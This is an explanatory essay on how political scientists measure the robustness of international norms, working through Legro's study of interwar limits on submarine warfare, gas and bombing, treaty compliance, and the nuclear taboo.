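# Measuring the robustness of international norms

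## What a norm is and what makes one robust

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states or other actors in world politics ought to behave. For example, armies ought to leave enemy medics alone, and governments ought to hold fair elections and not plunder their neighbours. Some norms survive wars and strong temptations to break them, while others fail the first time they are tested. Scholars of international relations describe this as a difference in robustness, or norm strength, which is how strongly actors accept a norm as binding and how far it guides what they do.

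For decades political scientists mostly neglected norms, in part because norms are hard to measure. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) attributed the neglect to the discipline's enthusiasm for quantification and, later, for methods from economics. Interest returned in the 1980s, but they admitted that norms had not become any easier to measure. Measurement is still a problem. According to a recent review chapter, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), assessments of robustness vary widely with the concepts behind them and have often led to competing conclusions.

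### The parts of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink give the usual definition of a norm, a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn’t a Norm?*, breaks this into an actor, an action that others expect of that actor, and a sense of ought. In the norm that good governments ought to regulate elections so that they are free and fair, governments are the actor, or addressee, regulating elections is the action, and the ought lies in the disapproval a government faces if it fails to do so. A community also has to share the expectation (otherwise it is one person's private belief), and the parts have to be specific enough for an observer to identify a violator. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?*, summarizes this as agreement about "who should do what".

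*Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, points out that identities are relational. A state is a great power only in comparison with other states, so the group that a norm addresses can change while the norm's wording stays the same.

A practice that lacks one of these parts is not a norm. American adults drink coffee in the morning, so there is an actor and an action, but this is only a habit because nobody thinks worse of an adult who skips it. Cristina Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* describes how a custom can become a social norm and later become a custom again, as with the white wedding dress. People behave the same way in both phases, so telling them apart requires knowing what happens to someone who stops.

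A shared interest can also produce regular conduct without any sense of obligation. Drivers keep to the right because everyone else does and they want to avoid a collision, and a driver who felt no obligation would do the same. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) use this example in *Things We Lost in the Fire* and count such conventions as one type of norm, adding that the types usually mix in practice. Separating the types is still useful for measurement, because conduct based purely on shared interest needs no norm to sustain it.

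Norms and interests diverge most in what economists call a collective action problem, where each actor does better by taking the selfish option but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry reports Edna Ullmann-Margalit's argument that such situations generate the norms that solve them, backed by sanctions. Restraint is more informative here than on the road, because the actor could have gained by acting selfishly.

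"Nobody should have to live on the streets" is a moral claim that doesn't specify who should act. A whole city may agree with it and feel sad about its homeless, but there is nobody to shame, because nobody in particular has failed to do what the others expected. Jurkovich calls such a claim a moral principle rather than a norm. She uses this distinction to answer Hadden and Seybert, who had asked why the "sustainable development norm" did not change states' conduct as theory predicted. She argues that it was never a norm, because no community had settled which actor should do what. Hadden and Seybert had treated the same vagueness as a stage in defining a norm, so the disagreement is partly about when to start using the word. Jurkovich's stricter usage has a clear advantage for measurement, because a campaign that never produced a shared expectation is not recorded as a weak norm.

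Law can also differ from norms. American law forbids people to stream films without paying for them, but students in Jurkovich's college dormitory did it anyway and lost no standing with anyone. Unlike a statute, which is law even if hardly anybody knows about it, a norm exists only to the extent that people share it. One community may share a norm that another does not, so a claim that a norm exists has to name the community in which it holds. For example, governments may accept an obligation that their own publics do not feel.

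Good deeds that go beyond duty are harder to tell from norm-following, because people praise both. In April 2017, forty-one donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. The donors spoke of responsibility, and the press coverage was favorable. But Jurkovich doubts that a government would have suffered for failing to pay what it pledged. If she is right, the pledges are not evidence of a norm of giving.

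### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a successful norm as passing through a life cycle of three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments do, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which states adopt it because others have, to look legitimate and to belong, often without any pressure at home. The last stage is internalisation, when people stop debating the norm and follow it as a matter of course. Tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, and some forty-eight countries followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines had the support of sixty states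 by May 1997, again about a third, and 124 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. It also matters whether the adopters include critical actors, the states without whose support the norm cannot achieve its aim. France and Britain both produced mines, so their support, which came in mid-1997, counted for more than that of a state that neither made nor used them. The critical actors need not all agree, however; the United States stayed out and the cascade still went ahead. The one-third figure is a pattern in past cases, and many norms never tip. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will.

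Deitelhoff and Zimmermann object that this model is too linear because it leaves little room for the disputes that continue long after states adopt a norm.

### Acceptance and conduct

A norm's robustness is how firmly its adopters hold to it, which the number of adopters does not measure. Robustness has two parts: acceptance, meaning that the norm's addressees regard it as binding on them, and guidance of conduct, meaning that they act differently because of it.

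Deitelhoff and Zimmermann put acceptance first. They argue that a norm rests on its addressees' shared belief that it obliges them, and that a breach does not automatically weaken it. A breach may even strengthen the norm if the violator pleads an exception or other states condemn the act. But constant breaches destroy the trust on which the belief depends. For a norm to be stable, they therefore require that its addressees still describe violations as violations and that compliance stay comparatively high. They give no figure for compliance, and say only that the level a norm can reach varies by norm.

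Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, lean much further towards acceptance. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including the norm against using mercenaries and the one that requires states to declare war formally. None had simply vanished; states had modified or replaced them, or they had become obsolete. Percy and Sandholtz argue that norms can withstand even high levels of non-compliance because they sit inside larger structures of rules. This is a good argument about survival, but survival is a lower bar than robustness. A norm may well survive when every government professes it and most ignore it, but it would still be unreliable.

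Acceptance of a norm can also be partial. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, distinguishes between the norm-based justification a state offers and what the state concludes should be done. Two governments can invoke the same norm and disagree about what it requires of them. Such a dispute over application usually harms the norm less than a challenge to whether it is right at all.

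Several other things can be mistaken for robustness, most easily compliance, which is conduct that matches what the norm demands, whatever the reason. A state that never had land mines complies with the ban on them, but it would have had none without the ban either. A norm guides a state only if the state acts differently than it would have without the norm, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

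Legal form is an unreliable guide to a norm's strength. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, warn that treaties do not always signal deeper acceptance or change practice, and that governments may vote for the same resolution for very different reasons. Conversely, strong norms sometimes have only weak legal backing.

Effectiveness, or whether a norm brings about the result its promoters wanted, is another separate matter. For example, inviting foreign monitors to elections is so common that some scholars treat it as a norm, but a government could invite them to every election and still rig every count.

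A norm's robustness does not depend on its moral worth. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms of racial superiority and divine right were once powerful because some groups believed in them and the rest took them for granted or had no choice. A usable scale of robustness would have to give the norms that supported slavery a high score for the centuries in which they held.

### The circularity problem

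Because norms guide conduct, every measure of robustness has to avoid circular reasoning. Suppose a scholar argues that states have refrained from using some weapon because the norm against it is strong, but the only evidence of the norm's strength is that states have refrained. The explanation then amounts to saying that states refrained because they refrained. No evidence could count against it, either. If a state did use the weapon, the scholar would rate the norm as weak, and the theory that strong norms produce restraint would hold whatever states did.

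Finnemore and Sikkink avoid circular reasoning by keeping the strength of a norm separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They look for evidence of the norm in what actors say to one another. In the 1990s, for example, the United States went on using land mines in South Korea and explained why it felt compelled to. Finnemore and Sikkink count this as evidence that the United States recognised the norm, even though its conduct counts against the norm, because a government that saw nothing wrong with mines would not have needed to explain using them.

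If only words count, a norm that governments recite and never follow scores as high as one that they follow even when it hurts their interests, so the measure leaves out one of the two sides of robustness. Scholars can also count conduct, as long as it is not the same conduct that they want to explain. Restraint in earlier wars may help to explain restraint in a later one, although an unchanged interest could explain both. Scholars can also use what third parties did to a violator, because that is the conduct of other actors. Or they can look for occasions when a government had good reason to break the norm and held back, and then read the records of its deliberations. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed three criteria, specificity, durability and concordance (roughly, how clear a norm is, how long it has lasted and how widely diplomats and treaties endorse it), which allow a scholar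 to rate a norm before looking at its effects.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most scholars now combine several kinds of evidence, as Simmons and Jo found in their survey of the field, because each kind has a weakness of its own:

- Texts, such as treaties and resolutions, record what governments were willing to sign, which may be more than they accept.
- Conduct shows whether the addressees do what the norm demands and leaves their reasons open.
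- Justifications are most telling when they excuse a breach, since a government that explains a good deed may only be claiming credit.
- Reactions to violations are the decisive evidence for Jurkovich, but a norm that nobody breaks gives rise to none.
- Beliefs, which scholars try to reach through opinion surveys and private records, come closest to acceptance itself and are the hardest to observe.

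## Specificity, durability and concordance

Between the world wars, governments negotiated limits on sinking merchant ships from submarines, using poison gas and bombing cities. In the Second World War, submarines sank merchant ships without warning almost from the start and air forces were bombing cities within a year, but the armies in Europe hardly used gas, although they had stocks of it. Jeffrey Legro set out to explain the difference in *Which Norms Matter?* (*International Organization*, 1997). He rated the strength of each limit on specificity, durability and concordance, and found that the stronger limits had not held better.

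### How the scoring works

Specificity covers how clear and simple a norm is and how well governments understand it. To score it, Legro asks whether governments disagree about what restraint means or how to put it into practice, whether the rule has many exceptions and conditions, and whether it is too complicated to follow.

A norm's durability depends on its age and on how well it has withstood violations and challenges. A scorer asks whether governments have long treated the norm as legitimate and whether those who broke it faced consequences.

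Concordance is a rule's acceptance in diplomacy and treaties. A rule scores higher if governments seem to agree on it, if they have committed their reputations to it in a public treaty, and if they joined without attaching special conditions.

Legro bases these ratings on evidence from before 1939 and uses them to predict what each government wanted to do once the war had begun. This is how he avoids the circularity problem, since nothing a government did in 1940 can change the rating that is meant to explain it. He predicts preferences rather than weapon use because a government that wanted to spare cities might still have bombed them in retaliation for an attack on its own. Its internal records can show what it wanted.

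The separation in time isn't perfect, because Legro scored the rules half a century after the war, knowing which ones had held. Words like "medium" also leave room for judgment. But a scorer influenced by hindsight would have been inclined to rate the gas rule strongest, and Legro ranked the submarine rule first overall.

### Three interwar rules

Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 contained the submarine rule. According to the text in lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, submarines had to follow the same law as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A captain could not sink a merchant ship before bringing its passengers, crew and papers to a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. In the official French version in LexFind, a database of Swiss legislation, a lifeboat counts as a place of safety only if the sea and weather are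 mild enough and land or another ship is close by.

Although the rule looks precise, it did not specify when a freighter stops being a merchant ship, which was the question that mattered most in a war. Governments disagreed about freighters that carried guns, and it was unclear how the rule applied to those that sailed in convoy or radioed a submarine's position to the navy. The rule therefore scores medium on specificity.

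The rule scores high on durability. The law on stopping and searching merchant ships is much older than the submarine. Germany broke it on a huge scale in the First World War, and Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Ira Holwitt's book of the same name, counts the German decision among the major causes of America's entry into that war. Governments then kept reaffirming the rule. When the rest of the London treaty expired at the end of 1936, Article 22 stayed in force, and a separate protocol repeated it word for word so that other states could join.

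The strongest reaction came in 1937, when unidentified submarines attacked merchant ships in the Mediterranean during the Spanish Civil War. Nine powers met at Nyon in Switzerland and agreed to suppress the attacks together. The preamble to their agreement, reproduced in lagen.nu's *Nyon Agreement, 1937*, refers to the London rules. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, called them the kernel of the arrangement in a broadcast summarised in Papers Past's *Against Piracy*, a newspaper report of the time. Time's *War in Spain Nine to Nyon* predicted that Britain and France would soon have as many as a hundred ships on patrol, including forty British destroyers. The patrols were to treat a submarine as an outlaw only if it attacked in breach of the London rules, so the powers evidently thought the rules clear enough to act on at sea.

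Concordance was very high. In July 1938, a minister told the British Parliament that thirty-seven countries had joined the protocol in addition to the eleven original signatories, for a total of forty-eight (Hansard, 1938). The list of parties in the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* includes every major naval power of the Second World War. Japan, Britain, the United States and Italy signed on the first day, and Germany joined seventeen days later.

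The rule against gas was very specific. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous gases and anything like them. Governments argued about whether this included tear gas, but otherwise an officer needed no legal advice to know whether a gas attack broke the rule.

The norm against gas warfare had low durability. States banned gas shells at The Hague in 1899, but the major armies of the First World War used gas in enormous quantities. Italy used it again in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion but no separate penalty for using gas, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia. Japan used gas in China soon afterwards and was not punished for it.

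Concordance was medium, because many states had joined the protocol but several important ones had not ratified it or had attached reservations. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it before the war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified it but reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first. Germany made the same reservation when war broke out. In its reply to a British inquiry, reproduced in Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* (1939), it promised to observe the ban but kept "full liberty of action" if the enemy broke it.

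The limits on bombing score low on specificity, durability and concordance. The oldest, an 1899 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, ran for only five years. States renewed it in 1907 until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. The other 1907 rules protected undefended places. As the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* explains, they left civilians in a defended town with no protection from indiscriminate bombardment, and a few guns might be enough to make a town defended.

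In 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague tried to do better with a draft that allowed bombing only against military objectives. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) noted that the draft never defined aerial bombardment. The draft also gave less protection to towns near the fighting on land, which an attacker could bomb if it had reason to think enough troops were concentrated there. No government ratified it, and Hansard (1930) records the British explanation that the powers concerned had not been able to agree.

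Meanwhile, several air forces bombed civilians in Spain and China in the late 1930s, as German, British and French aircraft had done in the First World War. The bombing drew protests, but no response like the patrols agreed at Nyon.

| Rule | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | medium | high | very high | high |
| Use of gas | very high | low | medium | medium |
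| Bombing of civilians | low | low | low | low |

If robust norms restrain governments, the submarine rule should have held best, but Germany abandoned it within months of going to war and the United States within hours.

### The test on eight cases

Legro compared these predictions with the preferences of individual countries in eight cases. In the three submarine cases, Britain wanted restraint, while Germany and the United States did not. In the two bombing cases, Germany preferred restraint and Britain was ready to go further. The government preferred restraint in all three gas cases.

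A high rating predicts that a country will want restraint, a low rating predicts that it won't, and each correct prediction earns a point. A medium rating predicts neither, so it earns half a point whatever the country wanted. The submarine rule's high rating correctly predicts Britain's preference but not those of the other two countries, which earns 1 point. The bombing rule's low rating is correct for Britain but not for Germany, which also earns 1 point. The gas rule's medium rating earns half a point for each of three countries, or 1.5 points. Norm robustness therefore scores 3.5 out of 8.

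Legro compared this with a rival explanation, the organisational culture of the armed forces, meaning the beliefs officers share about the proper way to fight. These beliefs shape what a service trains for and buys, and so what it can offer its government in wartime. A country will tend to want to use a forbidden form of warfare if its military culture favours it, and to respect the ban if the culture does not include it. Legro identified the culture from prewar plans, manuals and exercises, so the evidence for this explanation also predates the conduct it has to explain.

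Royal Navy officers expected battleships to decide a war at sea and thought of submarines as helpers of the fleet, so a ban on raiding merchant ships barely limited their plans. German submariners had built their service around raiding trade. The positions were reversed in air warfare. The Royal Air Force had based its case for independence on the idea that bombers could win a war by striking the enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to support armies in the field. Most army officers regarded gas as a nuisance that depended on the wind and slowed their own advance. Military culture fits the outcome in 7 of the 8 cases.

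The exception is the United States Navy. Its officers also planned for a great battle between fleets, so both its culture and the robustness of the norm predict restraint. But at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered the fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare" (HistoryNet, *Execute Against Japan*). That was about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to another review with the same title (Morgan 2016).

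Stark had prepared for the decision well in advance. Wisecup describes a March 1941 memorandum that recommended unrestricted warfare against Japan. The General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, rejected it, but Stark kept it, and it influenced his later decision. He knew that the State Department would never consent and did not raise the matter with it before the war, but he let the admiral commanding the Asiatic Fleet know what was coming. Morgan quotes the historian Samuel Flagg Bemis, who called the motives "coolly, studiously strategic". Submarines were the only American naval weapon that could reach across the Pacific at the start of the war, and Japan depended on its overseas trade.

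The norm had nevertheless strongly influenced the American crews. According to Wisecup, many commanders took Article 22 to mean that an enemy could hunt them as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. The navy trained them to be cautious and to fight fast, heavily armed warships, and very few of the tactics they later used against merchant shipping existed before the war. So the norm guided conduct for years in peacetime but was abandoned on the first day of the war.

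This also complicates the comparison between the two explanations. If the rule helped form the American submarine service's habits, then some of the effect that Legro's test attributes entirely to culture came indirectly from the norm.

### Each criterion on its own

Legro weighs the three criteria equally in the overall rating, and he had no strong reason to do otherwise. To check whether one criterion does better alone, the sums below apply his half-point scoring to each separately. They are an illustration and not part of Legro's article. Because the outcome was already known, they can at most suggest an idea to test on other norms.

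| Criterion | Submarines | Bombing | Gas | Total out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | medium: 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | low: 1 + 0 = 1 | very high: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 5.5 |
| Durability | high: 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | low: 1 + 0 = 1 | low: 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 |
| Concordance | very high: 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | low: 1 + 0 = 1 | medium: 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 3.5 |

Specificity performs much better than durability and concordance. A plausible reason is that both sides know at once if anyone has broken a ban as simple as "no gas". If a ban depends on whether a factory is a military objective, each side can believe that the other broke it first.

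But most of specificity's lead comes from the gas cases. Without them, specificity scores 2.5 out of 5 and the other two criteria score 2 each. Other explanations of restraint are also strongest for gas, because each side feared retaliation and few generals wanted the weapon. The bombing cases don't help compare the criteria, because one country wanted restraint and the other did not, so any rating would earn exactly 1 point.

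Eight cases are too few to settle how much weight each criterion deserves, and they provide only three sets of ratings, because each norm's ratings are the same for every country. If low counts as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4, then with equal weights the submarine rule averages 3, the gas rule about 2.3 and the bombing rule 1. If specificity gets half of the weight and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the submarine and gas rules tie at 2.75. Any larger share for specificity puts gas first. The eight cases support a share above half, but they can't show how far above, because 55 percent and 95 percent produce the same order.

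Other features of the test also call for caution. Rating every norm medium, without knowing anything about the cases, would earn 4 points, more than the 3.5 for overall robustness. Britain and Germany wanted opposite things on both submarines and bombing, so a single rating for each norm is either wrong about one of them or earns only half points. The highest total that norm ratings could earn is therefore 6 (low for submarines, anything for bombing, high for gas), compared with culture's 7. Part of culture's lead comes from having a separate prediction for every country. The norm explanation still fell far short of 6, but the margin is less impressive as a result.

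The result also depends on how one codes individual cases. Germany's preference for restraint in bombing is disputable, since the Luftwaffe bombed Warsaw heavily in September 1939. If Germany were coded as unwilling to show restraint, the score for specificity would rise to 6.5 and the score for culture would fall to 6.

### Weaknesses of the criteria

Specificity combines precision and simplicity, which can conflict. The 1899 declaration on gas was precise, banning projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine towards the French lines, and Germany's defenders could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile. The Geneva Protocol closed this loophole with a broader and simpler ban. Precise wording helps an honest government comply, but it also helps a dishonest one work out how far it can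 go without technically breaking the rule.

*Evading international law* (2017) treats evasion as a separate category, bad-faith compliance, in which an actor follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. The article calls evasion a false positive because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation. A scorer may therefore find few recorded breaches of a very specific rule because actors evade it rather than comply in good faith.

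The law on mercenaries is a modern example. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a mercenary by six conditions, all of which a fighter must meet. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that the definition leaves out almost every well-known modern case, including typical employees of the Wagner Group and the former Blackwater. Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, argues that a strong norm produced this flawed law, because states wrote into the definition exactly what they found objectionable about mercenaries and so separated them from other fighters. If Percy is right, a scorer who read only the treaty would misjudge the norm by inferring that states never cared much about it. Legro's wording partly guards against this, since he asks how governments understand the rule and whether they haggle over it, which requires diplomatic records as well as the legal text.

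Durability has a different fault, in that a norm's age has very little effect on its score. The submarine rule and the ban on gas both existed before 1914, and armed forces broke both on a large scale in the First World War. The submarine rule scores high and the gas ban low mainly because of what happened to violators. Unrestricted submarine warfare helped to bring the United States into the war against Germany, and attacks in the Mediterranean led to the deployment of destroyers. Italy faced no additional penalty for using gas in Ethiopia. A scorer would learn more by recording a norm's age and the reactions to its violation separately, since the two can diverge, as when a rule is old because nobody has ever had a reason to break it.

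The length of time a norm has been legally in force can be almost meaningless as a measure of its robustness. The renewed declaration on balloons was to last until the end of a conference that no government ever convened, so it never expired. After a world war full of air raids, *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* still described it as arguably binding on the states that had ratified it. A norm with a low score can also gain strength later. The air rules of 1923 failed at the time, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that lawyers now consider large parts of them customary law, binding on everyone.

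Concordance is the easiest criterion to count and probably the easiest to misread. Governments affirmed the submarine rule in 1922, 1930, 1936 and 1937, which may show deep agreement or may show that they doubted the rule would hold, since they had little reason to reaffirm a rule that everyone took for granted. Legro in effect replies to this doubt with his question about treaties, which implies that a government that affirms a rule in public commits its reputation to it, and so suffers more for breaking the rule than if it had said nothing. That is reasonable as long as other governments hold the violator to its word. The submarines that prompted the Nyon patrols were Italian, and Italy had signed the protocol on its first day, but the nine powers at Nyon chose not to name it.

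The pledges governments made in September 1939 were a poor guide to what followed. Roosevelt (1939), in the telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, asked the governments on both sides to declare that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents also refrained. Hitler replied that he endorsed the request "unconditionally", but added in the same message that the German order to spare non-military targets depended on the enemy doing likewise. Within days his government gave its conditional promise on gas, which lasted even though the similar pledge on bombing did not.

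Researchers who count a norm's supporters must also decide what counts as support. Hansard (1939) records that the Assembly of the League, with forty-nine states represented, adopted a resolution in 1938 that declared the intentional bombing of civilians illegal. That is one more state than had joined the submarine protocol, yet concordance scores low for bombing and very high for submarines. The scores are defensible, since a resolution binds less than a treaty and the British government was still considering how to put this one into practice five months later. But they depend on a judgement about the form of the commitment as well as the number of states. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* still lists concordance among the dimensions by which scholars assess norms, often alongside later indicators such as compliance and institutionalisation.

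Some of the forty-eight parties to the submarine protocol mattered more than others. Seven, including Switzerland, Nepal and the Holy See, had no coastline and no means of breaking their promise not to torpedo merchant ships. The rule depended on a handful of critical actors with large submarine fleets. A better count would give the most weight to states that had the weapon and stood to gain from using it. Even that count would have been very high for submarines in 1939, because Germany, Japan and the United States had all accepted the rule.

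## What compliance shows, and nuclear non-use as the hard case

People who want to know whether a norm is strong usually look first at compliance. This can badly mislead them when a state has no means of breaking the rule, like the landlocked parties to the submarine protocol, but also when a state does have the means.

### Restraint that owes nothing to the norm

A state may be able to break a norm but have no wish to. Sweden could have invaded Norway at almost any time in the past century, but no Swedish government wanted to, so the long peace between them is weak evidence for a norm against conquest. Fear of retaliation can also restrain a state, as it helped to do with gas in the Second World War, so we can't tell from an unused stockpile alone whether its owner held back out of fear or principle.

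States may comply with a rule because it requires very little of them. In the early 1990s several treaty specialists pointed out that states nearly always keep their treaties, and concluded that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that governments mostly sign treaties that require them to change little. They define a treaty's depth as the distance between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. Members of a shallow treaty comply without being forced because they have hardly any reason to cheat. Deeper treaties need more punishment because members have more to gain from cheating.

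A compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing the depth. Suppose that ten countries would each emit 100 units of some pollutant if left alone. If a treaty limits each country to 98 units and all ten just meet the limit, emissions fall by 20 units. If the limit is 60, and seven countries just meet it while three carry on as before, emissions fall by 280. The strict treaty reduces emissions fourteen times as much, although its compliance rate is only 70 percent.

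Governments also choose which treaties to join, and they tend to join those they expect to keep. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, members promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels. Emissions in the member countries fell a long way, but several members had already decided on such cuts, and Britain and the United States stayed out. When Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) accounted for which countries had chosen to join, they found that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

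### Violations that leave a norm standing

Violations, by contrast, can make a norm look weaker than it is. Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization: A State of the Art on an Art of the State*, argue that one breach cannot refute a norm, and that even many breaches need not. A clear exception counts against a law of physics because the law is a claim about what always happens, whereas a norm is a claim about what ought to happen. People drive drunk every night, yet nobody concludes that there is no norm against it. For Kratochwil and Ruggie, the significance of a breach depends largely on how the community judges it and responds to it.

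Taken by itself, the argument would mean that no evidence could show a norm to be weak. If half of all drivers were drunk and nobody minded, it would be odd to call the norm against drunk driving robust. Breaches must therefore be some evidence against a norm's robustness, but it is hard to decide how much.

### How much one act of restraint is worth

A standard rule of probability can help here. It starts from the prior odds, meaning how much likelier an observer thinks it is that the norm binds a government than that it does not, before seeing what the government does. If the government then holds back, the rule is:

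*posterior odds = prior odds × P(restraint if the norm binds) / P(restraint if it does not)*

P stands for probability. The fraction measures how much better the norm accounts for the restraint than its absence does. If the government would have held back anyway, the two probabilities are nearly equal, the fraction is close to 1, and the observer has learned almost nothing about the norm.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on the occasion.

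| What the government does | Probability if the norm binds | Probability if it does not | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back in a quiet year | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Holds back in a crisis | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Breaks the norm in a crisis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Breaks the norm in a quiet year | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

An observer who is initially 50 percent confident that the norm binds would become 51 percent confident after seeing compliance in one quiet year, or 80 percent confident after seeing it in one crisis. Twenty quiet years would multiply the odds by about 2.3, raising confidence from 50 to 70 percent. It would take 34 quiet years to match one crisis.

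Even that overstates the evidence from the quiet years, because it assumes that they are independent, meaning that a quiet 1975 doesn't make a quiet 1976 more likely except through the norm itself. In practice, whatever kept a government out of trouble in one year, such as having no enemies, usually lasts into the next. If the same cause accounts for all twenty quiet years, together they provide little more evidence than one year would.

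The table also quantifies Kratochwil and Ruggie's argument. A breach in a crisis cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were, which is a serious loss but far from a refutation, and one later crisis in which the government holds back restores them. A breach in a quiet year does slightly more damage, because a government that breaks a norm for almost no gain cannot have cared much about it.

The rule treats a norm as either binding or not, although robustness is a matter of degree. It also requires someone to estimate the probabilities, and the hardest to estimate is the chance of restraint without the norm. Most of the argument over nuclear weapons is about that probability.

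### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Treating the 81 years since as independent quiet years would multiply the odds that a binding norm exists by about 28. The calculation is worthless because, for much of that time, fear of retaliation gave the most heavily armed states the same strong reason not to attack one another. If fear alone would hold a government back in 95 of 100 crises, and fear and the norm together in 99, then non-use in a crisis between two nuclear powers is no stronger evidence of the norm than a quiet year.

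The informative cases are those in which the enemy could not reply with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999) points out many such cases in *The Nuclear Taboo*. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had either a monopoly or an overwhelming lead. Later, the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq, nor did Britain against Argentina in the Falklands War or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Non-nuclear states also attacked nuclear ones, which suggests that they did not expect a nuclear reply. Tannenwald's explanation is a taboo, an especially forceful prohibition that people come to take for granted. She avoids the circularity problem by defining the taboo as a belief about using the weapons, separate from the fact that nobody has used them. She claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, not that it is the whole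 or even most of it.

To test this, Tannenwald reads the records of American deliberations. If only material considerations mattered, officials should have talked about escalation, suitable targets and the supply of bombs. If a taboo also influenced them, some should have talked about it too, either because they feared the consequences of offending other people or because they treated the taboo as a reason in itself ("we just don't do things like this"). She regards the second kind of talk as a sign of a more robust norm.

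In 1945, few American officials had misgivings about using the atomic bomb, and those who did had to make the case against it. Officials had assumed for years that they would use the bomb once it was ready, and firebombing had already destroyed much of urban Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon.

Five years later, in Korea, the burden had begun to shift. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that an atomic attack might achieve no more than a conventional one and still have a vastly different effect on world opinion, because the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that he was considering its use, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning, saw nothing militarily new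 in atomic weapons but still found them "offensive to all morality". The air force's chief of staff tried the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River. It barely marked the concrete, and he reported that only a nuclear weapon would do, but the United States did not use one.

The same records also contain plenty of evidence for a material explanation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia while Europe needed defending. They saw few good targets in Korea, and they worried that if an atomic bomb failed to decide the battle, the weapon would no longer deter anyone. If these reasons alone would have stopped Truman six times in ten, and the norm raised that to nine in ten, non-use in Korea multiplies the odds by 1.5, not 4. The restraint was also conditional. In April 1951 General Ridgway received authority for an atomic strike if China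 launched a major air attack from outside Korea, which fits poorly with Dean Rusk's recollection decades later that Truman "never spent an instant" thinking about all-out war on China's cities.

Tannenwald replies that a material explanation cannot explain why officials spoke in moral terms, and that some of the material facts may result from the norm. An air force may lack plans for a nuclear strike because its leaders assumed that nobody would order one. She also answers the suspicion that officials talk about morality for show by pointing out that some of those who described a taboo wanted to be rid of it. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They had no motive to invent an obstacle to their own policy.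 This is probably the best evidence that the norm existed by then, although it is also evidence that the two most important people in American foreign policy did not share it.

The later wars are harder to interpret. Tannenwald argues that American leaders gave little serious thought to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991 because they had internalized the taboo. But officials also tend not to discuss options they consider useless, so the records could show the same lack of discussion under either explanation. When officials did study the question, they often found that the weapons would not have helped much. In 1967 JASON, a group of physicists advising the Pentagon, concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam. Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1991, recalled in his memoirs that damaging a single Iraqi division dispersed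 in the desert would have taken a considerable number of tactical nuclear weapons.

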